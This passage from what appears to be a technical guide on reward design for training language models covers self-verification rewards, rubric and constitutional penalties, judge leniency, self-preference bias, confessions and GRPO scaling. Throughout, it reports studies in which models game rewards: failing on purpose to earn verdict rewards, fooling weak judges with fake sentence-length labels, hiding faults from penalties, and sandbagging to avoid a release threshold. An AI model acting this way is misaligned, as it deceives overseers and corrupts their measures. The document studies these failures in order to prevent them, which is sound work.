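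Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They compared a reward model's activations on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and used the average difference as a probe for hedging. They then removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. Afterwards, each reward model scored direct wording higher on questions where it ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording higher where it ranked a wrong answer first.

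## How is a model penalised for misjudging its own answer?

A model can also judge its answer with a verdict instead of a percentage. After answering, it writes "correct" or "wrong", which researchers call self-verification. A program compares the answer with a key and then checks whether the verdict matches the result. If it doesn't, V in the composite reward is 1 and the penalty is subtracted from the model's reward. Many developers instead add a bonus when the verdict matches, which has the same effect under GRPO if the bonus equals the penalty.

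Rewarding only correct answers doesn't reliably teach a model to judge them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then measured how accurately the models judged solutions written by another model:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
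|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training did almost equally well, so the evidence for a separate verdict reward is clearest in the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge answers solved 38.4% of problems on six mathematics tests, nearly matching the 38.9% solved by the model trained to solve them, and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

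### Why blind approval scores well

A model rewarded for correctly judging its own answers can earn that reward without checking them. If it approves every answer and 90% of them are right, it earns the bonus 90% of the time. This is a simple illustrative calculation, not a result from a published study.

Now suppose the model does check its answers, passing 90% of the right ones and catching 80% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89% of the time. This useful check earns slightly less than blind approval, which is right 90% of the time. Right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so the check wrongly rejects 9% of all answers and correctly rejects only 8%.

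*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that fit this pattern. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, solved 82% of the problems in a mathematics test and judged 80% of its own solutions correctly. But the F1 score for those judgements, here the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, was only 27%. Since overall accuracy was so high, the low score must come from the wrong solutions, most of which the model approved.

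The remedy is to give right and wrong answers equal weight. Chen, Wang and colleagues put equal numbers of each in every training batch, since most of a model's answers are often wrong early in training and right later. Yang and colleagues keep all the answers and give the rarer kind more weight. In the example above, blind approval would then score 50% and the real check 85%.

Balancing also changes what a verdict means. The model now does best by approving only answers that are more likely to be right than its average answer, rather than any answer that is more likely right than wrong. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and one of its answers has an 85% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.85/0.9, or 0.94, for approving that answer and 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, for rejecting it. A "wrong" verdict from such a model is useful for choosing between answers, but it doesn't mean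 the answer is probably wrong.

### When failing on purpose pays

Rewarding a model for judging its own answer correctly can encourage it to fail deliberately, as some confidence rewards also do. Suppose a correct answer earns α and a correct verdict on it earns β. The model can write nonsense, label it "wrong" and collect β every time.

An honest attempt with probability p of success earns αp, plus β if the verdict is right. In the worst case the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so its best verdict is whichever is more likely. The average reward is then

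αp + β × max(p, 1 − p)

When p is below one half, this equals β + p(α − β), which is more than β only if α exceeds β. When p is one half or more, it equals (α + β)p, which is also more than β if α exceeds β. The table sets α at 1:

| Chance of being right | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
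| Failing on purpose | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At β = 2, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying on every question that the model has less than a two-thirds chance of getting right. A model that judged its answers perfectly would always gain from trying, since it would earn αp + β. But a developer can't count on perfect judgement at the start of training, so α should exceed β.

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its answer and its verdict on that answer in one go, which avoids a second round of generation. Instead of adding separate scores for the two, it rewards a correct verdict more when the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 with the right verdict and 0.5 with the wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model admits it and 0 otherwise.

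Trying is therefore always better than failing on purpose, which earns 0.25, because an honest attempt labelled "wrong" earns 0.25 + 0.25p, where p is the chance that the answer is right. But a right verdict adds 0.5 to the reward for a right answer and only 0.25 to the reward for a wrong one. The model therefore does best by approving any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right, which worsens the bias towards approval. Even so, Pan, Bao and colleagues report better verdicts and answers than earlier methods, in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and with 51% to 71% of the training time.

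### Judging proofs without an answer key

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with a key, so a developer needs another way to decide whether the model's verdict is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, train a verifier for this purpose and then use it to train a proof generator. The method has four main steps:

1. Mathematicians score sample proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0.
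2. The verifier learns to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. It earns 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts' score.
3. A "meta-verifier" checks whether the flaws are real. Without this check, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Experts grade a sample of the verifier's analyses, the meta-verifier learns to predict those grades, and its grade then multiplies the verifier's reward.
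4. The generator writes a proof, followed by its own list of flaws and its own score. The verifier scores the proof, and the meta-verifier grades the generator's analysis.

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so some of the improvement may reflect the verifier being trained to get high ratings from it.

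The generator's verdict needs its own reward because the generator often claimed that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For output in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. With m at 1, the outcomes are:

| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
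|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Small errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

These weights pass the test above, since 0.76 is more than three times 0.24. Suppose the generator's proofs of a hard theorem score 0.1 on average. If it honestly rates them 0, its average reward is 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.29, which is more than the 0.24 it would get for writing a worthless proof and correctly rating it 0.

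The factor m could still undo this. Flaws are harder to find in a serious attempt than in an empty page, so the analysis of a serious attempt may get a lower grade. If m averaged 0.5 for serious attempts and 1 for empty ones, an attempt at the same theorem would earn only 0.18, and giving up would earn a higher reward until the average proof score reached about 0.19. This probably didn't happen often, given the strong final results, but a developer who copies the weights should watch for it on the hardest problems.

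As the generator improves, its errors become harder for the verifier to find. Shao and colleagues therefore label each new proof by running the verifier on it many times and having the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

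The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own verifier.

The competition results come from an extensive search, so they don't show how much the verdict reward contributed. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. A more direct test used shortlisted Olympiad problems, with 32 separate attempts at each. The proofs the generator scored highest also received clearly higher scores from the verifier than the average attempt. On problems it couldn't fully solve, the generator usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. The model is far larger than those in most experiments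 on penalties, so a small model might not learn to criticise its proofs this well.

### Reading the verdict from the last token

Writing out an analysis for every answer is expensive. LaSeR, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, gets a verdict from a single extra token. When the model has finished its answer, a program reads the probability that the next token would be a particular special token that the model never otherwise uses. In an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the natural logarithm of this probability is about −23 whatever the answer, so the program computes

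score = 0.1 × (ln P + 23)

The score starts near 0. Training adds a loss equal to the squared difference between the score and a target of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A score above 0.5 counts as approval.

The token's probability only has to rise to about two in a million to reach a score of 1, so the model still almost never writes it. Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training, which pushes the probability of a "correct" token to 1. This interfered with the model's reasoning and lowered its training reward.

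The loss is a Brier penalty in another form, so the score that minimises it is the true probability that the answer is right, apart from the shift that balancing causes. The loss adjusts the score directly and isn't part of the reward for the answer, so it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

The table averages five mathematics tests, or three for the smallest model. F1 is the harmonic mean described above, so blind approval would score 0:

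| Model | Problems solved, GRPO | Problems solved, LaSeR | Verdict F1, GRPO | Verdict F1, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The models trained with plain GRPO had to write their verdicts when prompted, without training for that task, so a large gap is unsurprising. Comparing the LaSeR models with specialised graders is more informative. A 72-billion-parameter reward model had F1 scores of 80.0 and 76.8 on answers from the two 7-billion-parameter LaSeR models, about the same as those models' scores on their own answers.

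LaSeR also uses the model's score of its own answer in training. That score determines 10% of each answer's advantage, and the answer key determines the other 90%. Removing the model's score made little difference. The share of problems solved fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points, and F1 changed by less than a point.

The method worked less well outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score during training was only 65 to 70, and feeding its scores back into the advantage made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because the model reasons less well on those subjects and the 1.5-billion-parameter grader that supplied the truth labels made too many errors. The grader's accuracy limits how reliable a verdict reward can make the model.

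### Comparing two answers

A model that judges its answers one at a time may also give most of them the same high mark. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote 16 programs for one problem and scored 12 of them 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. When the model compared the programs in pairs, scoring both at once, it picked a correct one.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and score pairs of them. The verdict reward is 1 minus the distance between the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the truth, averaged over the two programs. Singh and colleagues describe two ways in which this reward can fail:

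- In "safe bet collapse", the model gives everything a middling score. If half of the programs are correct and the model can't tell which, a score of 0.5 earns as much on average as a guess of 0 or 1. They therefore pay nothing unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth.
- In the "empty solution loop", the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. This is deliberate failure again. They therefore use a pair for training only if at least one of its programs is correct.

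The restriction on pairs also has a drawback, which is that a model that scores every program 10 now earns 0.5 on a mixed pair and 1 on a pair of correct programs, so it always earns at least half of the maximum.

On one set of programming problems, the model trained to compare programs in pairs picked a correct program 53.9% of the time, versus 47.4% for a model trained to score them one at a time. The first model made 32 comparisons per problem and the second made 16 judgements, so the extra checking may explain part of the gap. But in tests without any special training, comparing pairs also worked better when both methods used the same number of model calls.

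Training on pairs also improved the programs themselves. Without any selection between candidates, the share of correct programs on three tests was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than after training for correctness alone. The comparison is fair in its use of computing because each method had eight outputs per problem, and the pair method used half of them for verdicts.

### When the model's own verdict becomes the reward

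The methods above check the model's verdict against an answer key, a set of tests or a separately trained verifier, so a model that approves a wrong answer lowers its reward. For tasks without a key, a developer might use the model's own verdict as the reward, but then approving an answer raises the reward whether or not the answer is right.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Another model turned each prompt into a checklist, a grader answered yes or no for each item, and the reward was based on the share of items that passed. When the model in training was also the grader, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The measured reward rose over the same period, as the grader moved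 closer to answering yes to every item.

Dash and colleagues name two causes, one of which is that the model makes the same errors when grading answers as when writing them. The answers it produces most readily are also the ones it is most likely to overrate, so a grader that does well on a general test may do badly on the answers it has to score.

The other cause is that the model uses the same parameters to answer and to grade, so a training update can raise the reward by making the grader more lenient as well as by improving the answers. The training objective does not favour better answers over easier marking. With a separate grader, the model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the grader already scores highly.

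In another experiment from the same paper, a frozen copy of the starting model acted as grader, and the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The frozen grader shared the starting model's errors but couldn't become more lenient during training. This suggests that shared errors prevented any improvement and shared parameters caused the collapse, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the runs had different lengths.

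Soft-SVeRL keeps the shared grader and adds four safeguards:

- The grader votes several times on each item, which reduces random errors.
- The model also trains as a grader on examples with known labels.
- It trains on its own recent answers as well, if the votes on an item are clear enough. With eight votes, at least six must be yes, or at most three.
- A penalty discourages yes votes on items in answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

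Dash and colleagues changed these one at a time, in runs of 100 steps:

| Set-up | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, leniency penalty of 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Leniency penalty reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Recent answers added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

Each change added less than one point, or about four of the 541 test prompts, so their order of importance is uncertain. The stronger penalty probably suppressed deserved approvals along with undeserved ones. All four set-ups included the labelled examples and some leniency penalty, so the table doesn't show what either contributed by itself. The runs were a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or only delay it.

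The same starting model improved much more with a better grader, reaching 82.4% after 200 steps when graded by GPT-OSS-20B, a separate open model. Sharing the parameters avoids running a second model, but these results give developers who can run one little reason to do without it.

A separate grader doesn't fully remove the danger, because a model can also learn to write wrong answers that look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained for five rounds on its own approval. The approval rate stayed near 90% while accuracy on new questions hardly changed. Judges from other model families were fooled too. After the first round, all three families of judges newly accepted 255 answers, including 117 whose earlier versions none of them had accepted. When an answer key supplied the reward instead, approval didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about three points.

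The effect was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted 13% of its own wrong answers before training, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B. This rate is easy to measure on a sample of labelled answers, and measuring it seems a sensible check before using a model's verdicts as a reward.

The collapse can also come late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy at first improved under its own evaluation, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add empty assurances that no other conclusion was logically possible. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. That is easy to do in mathematics, but checks against written principles have no answer key to draw on.

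## Can failing a check against written principles be turned into a penalty?

A developer can write down a principle, have a language model check each answer against it, and subtract points when the answer fails. If the model checks its own answers, this is a constitutional self-check, and V in the composite reward is 1 when an answer fails. Without an answer key, the penalty is only as accurate as the judge. A model that judges itself can also avoid the penalty by never reporting a failure.

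### Constitutional AI ranks answers in pairs

The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be less harmful. Instead of collecting human labels for harmful answers, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". The training had two stages:

1. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticised each answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from the list, then rewrote the answer. After several rounds, the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers.
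2. The model produced two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. These choices trained a reward model, whose score became the reward in reinforcement learning.

This reward is based on comparing two answers, so it doesn't subtract a fixed amount for each failed principle. One answer wins the comparison even if both break a principle, and one loses even if both respect it. The reward model also combines all the principles and human ratings of helpfulness into a single score, so a developer can't directly set the penalty for breaking one principle.

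The rankings have biases too. In their review of reward design, Pan and colleagues note that models tend to prefer their own text and to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. The ranking model was also overconfident when it reasoned in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%.

### Scoring each principle separately

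Later methods replaced the comparison with yes-or-no checks. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI broke their rules about refusals into short statements about a reply, for example that it contains an apology or judges the user. A grader model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. A program then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model, so any unwanted feature with a negative weight acted as a penalty term.

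In 2025 and 2026, many developers began using a separate rubric for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Each check has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. An answer passes a check by having the wanted feature or avoiding the fault, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it passes. This is the same as

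R = 1 − (Σ|w| over failed checks) / (Σ|w| over all checks)

Under GRPO, the formula is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each failed check, because all the sampled answers to a prompt share the same rubric.

As an invented example, take the principle "do not claim more certainty than the evidence allows". The source is a report on a trial in which 40 nurses took a supplement and said they slept better than a comparison group. The researchers call the result preliminary. A developer might split the principle into four checks:

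- The answer states a tentative finding as settled (fault, weight 4).
- It extends the finding beyond the people in the trial (fault, weight 3).
- It says how small the trial was (wanted, weight 2).
- It hedges something that the source states plainly (fault, weight 1).

| Answer | Weight of failed checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "This supplement improves sleep in adults." | 4 + 3 + 2 | 0.1 |
| "A trial of 40 nurses proves that the supplement improved their sleep." | 4 | 0.6 |
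| "In a preliminary trial, 40 nurses reported better sleep with the supplement." | 0 | 1.0 |
| "There may have been a trial, perhaps of 40 nurses, hinting that they slept better." | 1 | 0.9 |
| "I can't comment on this." | 2 | 0.8 |

Refusing to comment earns 0.8 because three of the four checks test for faults, and an empty answer has none. The rest of the reward has to offset this. Hedging heavily about the trial lowers the score by only 0.1, so this developer would probably get a model that hedges too much.

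The effect of each weight also depends on what else is in the rubric. If the developer adds checks on content with a total weight of 90, the penalty for stating a tentative finding as settled falls from 0.4 to 0.04.

Splitting the principle makes it easier to apply, but the judge still has to decide whether "shows" is as strong as "proves". Without a source, the judge also has to know how strong the evidence is. These checks cover the wording of one answer, so they don't measure calibration.

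### What happens when the judge is too generous

Even experts can disagree when they share a rubric. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' replies using the same rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judge models with the majority vote of a panel consisting of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge "wrongly passes" a check here if it passes one that the panel fails. All figures are shares of all verdicts:

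| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly passed, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the checks that the judge had started to pass since the last measurement and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

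With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the apparent progress was probably not real. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in much the same way on medical questions.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

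The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for roughly a third of the total. They passed answers that met only some of a check's requirements, credited points that the answer never made, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. Splitting checks with several requirements into separate checks should prevent some of the partial passes, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that.

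A better judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. The panel compared the starting medical model with the version trained using the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

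The likely reason is that the rubrics contained few penalties. Checks for content the answer should include had 90.2% of the weight, while checks for correctness or for faults to avoid had only 8.6%. Training raised the model's pass rate on inclusion checks from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its pass rate on the other checks fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

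This evidence is correlational, and each setup had only one training run. But it fits what Wang and colleagues found when they rewarded coverage alone.

### Models go easy on their own text

A constitutional self-check adds another source of error, because the model judges its own answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as both writers and judges. They used instructions and programming tests that a computer can mark, so they knew which checks each answer had failed. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

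For simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The bias was clearer on programming tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 and GPT-5 a ratio of 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio probably compares small error rates. Some of the bias may come from models repeating their own mistakes when they grade, as Dash and colleagues described.

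On HealthBench, where the checks are more subjective, the results were mixed. With a majority vote of five models as the reference, GPT-5 favored itself, with a ratio of 1.54, but Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself than on others, with a ratio of 0.71. Checks for faults were more prone to the bias than checks for good features, which is a problem for penalties because they are checks for faults. Letting several models vote reduced the bias in the instruction test but didn't eliminate it.

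Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, report little or no self-preference when four models revised text to meet checkable instructions. This is consistent with the other study's weak results for simple instructions. Models have less room to favour their own text when a rule concerns commas than when it concerns excessive certainty.

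A model's rating of an action can also depend on where the action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails. Each action appeared either in a user message in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

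In a programming test, ratings from a fresh conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same turn. Ratings rose most for faulty code. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that contained a planted security flaw.

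Telling the model that it had written the code changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten, and letting it reason for longer didn't consistently help. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code, so a developer who tests a judge only on other models' answers could miss the bias. In the programming test, that approach would have given an AUROC of 0.99 for every layout.

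The simplest precaution is to copy the answer into a new conversation before asking for the verdict. That avoids the effect of the layout, but the model can still repeat its own errors. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long, realistic sessions is unknown.

### Why admitting a failure shouldn't trigger the penalty

Suppose a developer applies a penalty of λ when a model reports that its answer broke a principle. If the model doesn't report the violation, a separate check catches it with probability d and triggers the same penalty, so the average penalty is dλ. Unless the check catches every violation, the model is penalized less on average for not reporting them.

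For example, a group might contain four answers that all break the principle, with only one report admitting the fault. If λ is 1 and there is no separate check, the rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0. The honest report gets an advantage of −0.75 and each of the others gets +0.25, so training makes honest reports rarer without correcting the fault itself.

Self-verification against an answer key doesn't have this problem, because an honest verdict raises the reward there. For principles without a key, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes separating the report from the answer. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a "confession" with three parts:

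- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
- an analysis of whether it met each of them
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score affects only the training of the confession. The answer keeps its reward even if the confession describes cheating. Bani-Harouni and colleagues separate stated confidence from the answer in the same way.

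The judge doesn't know for certain what the model did, so the method relies on honesty being easier than lying. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task that the model can solve properly 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The model therefore gets more reward for its answer, on average, by using the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half of the time, but the model can instead admit it and show exactly how it worked. The honest confession gets more reward on average if it convinces the judge more than half of the time.

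OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge's accuracy on the answers fell during training, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

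OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess, so the share of violations that go unreported is higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, it failed to confess 22% of its violations.

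Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. After training, confessions were more likely to identify the instruction the model had broken, instead of expressing uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

Results on one test of "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose, seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below a score that would have stopped its release.

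Most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore better suited to deliberate shortcuts, such as claiming to have checked a date without doing so, than to hallucinations. If a model treats 1871 as the correct date for the Suez Canal, it won't report the date as a mistake.

The format may also make the model lenient, since the answer is in its own previous turn. Khullar and colleagues give confessions as an example of this format. Barak and colleagues see it as an advantage that the model can draw on its internal activations from when it wrote the answer, but they hadn't yet measured how much this helps.

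They also compared confessions with monitoring the model's written reasoning. A monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the reasoning, but those tests mostly measured whether something like a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't quite what confessions are for. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning. But a confession covers only what the developer thought to ask about, so it can miss unexpected problems that written reasoning might reveal.

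Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. A developer who deducted points from the answer for each confessed fault would bring back the incentive to hide faults. It is safer to use confessions to identify common faults, then build a separate detector for them.

### Adding penalties as new faults appear

Baldo and colleagues automate the search for faults with a method called Dynalize. The ordinary reward comes from a reward model, and each active penalty that applies to an answer deducts a further 0.5:

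R = R_RM − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply)

The list of penalties changes during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the current list. It looks for flaws in the answers that the reward model scored above their group's average, since training is about to reinforce those.
2. It describes a flaw in a way that a judge can check in a single answer. The flaw has to appear in answers to at least two prompts.
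3. Another check discards proposals that overlap with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every answer against the whole list. If none of the answers in a step triggers a penalty, the program drops it. It can return later.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing short stories. The reward models had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists and of readers. Language models graded the results on separate tests, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories:

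| Task and training | Best score | Average score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the test scores fell. The counselling model began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty for conversational filler was added to the list.

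By the end of training, Dynalize had produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Some of the rarer counselling faults disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones, such as asking several questions at once, only became less frequent. Over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one of the 20 faults, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

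Fixing the reward model instead didn't work. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the faults to its original training set of roughly 30,000, but its accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The counselling model trained on it then exploited mostly different faults. Training on multi-turn conversations didn't prevent the problem either.

These results are promising, but no people rated the answers. The model that proposed the penalties also graded both tests, although grading by two other models confirmed the gain in counselling. The method can only react to faults that are already visible in the answers. Baldo and colleagues also tried it on only one kind of task at a time.

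When a model writes its own list of faults, the list can also conflict with the principle in the earlier example. Two of the 20 counselling penalties are for hedging. One applies when a reply puts a self-protective disclaimer before an observation, such as calling it a hunch that may be wrong, and the other when a reply wraps a question in qualifying phrases. Unnecessary hedges may well annoy a client, but a counsellor often has to guess at what a client feels. If the model says it is guessing, its reply could pass a check for excessive certainty and still lose 0.5 for hedging.

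## What happens when several penalties are weighted and trained together?

The Suez Canal example used penalty weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With only the largest penalty, answering would be worthwhile if the chance of being right were more than one in three. But a mistake that incurs all three penalties loses 1 in total, which raises the break-even chance to one in two. Training with all three penalties can therefore make a model more cautious than training with any one of them.

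The training algorithm can then change the weights again.

### How GRPO rescales a penalty

Standard GRPO calculates each advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group has four wrong answers with a reward of −λ and four abstentions with a reward of 0, the mean is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. Each wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of −1 and each abstention gets +1, for any positive λ.

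The weight matters again when the group also contains correct answers. These are the advantages in a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions:

| λ | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.67 | +0.33 |
| 9 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 |

Raising λ from 1 to 9 hardly changes the advantage of a wrong answer. It mainly shrinks the gap between a correct answer and an abstention, from 1.41 to 0.25, so a very heavy penalty weakens the incentive to answer correctly instead of abstaining.

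Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also override the developer's confidence threshold. If only one of eight samples attempts an answer, its advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ for a wrong answer. Training then favors attempting an answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set λ to 9 to require 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a result by Che and colleagues that describes this effect, and note that He and colleagues leave out the division when a reward for abstaining is meant to set a confidence target.

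A proper scoring rule can fail for the same reason. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), whom Bottman and Oblomkov also cite, found that the division makes GRPO overconfident about random outcomes. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose all eight samples give the same answer, and such answers are right 70% of the time. Four samples state 70% confidence, four state 90%, and the reward is minus the Brier penalty:

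| | 70% stated | 90% stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the answer is right | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Reward if the answer is wrong | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Average reward | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Average advantage after the division | −0.4 | +0.4 |

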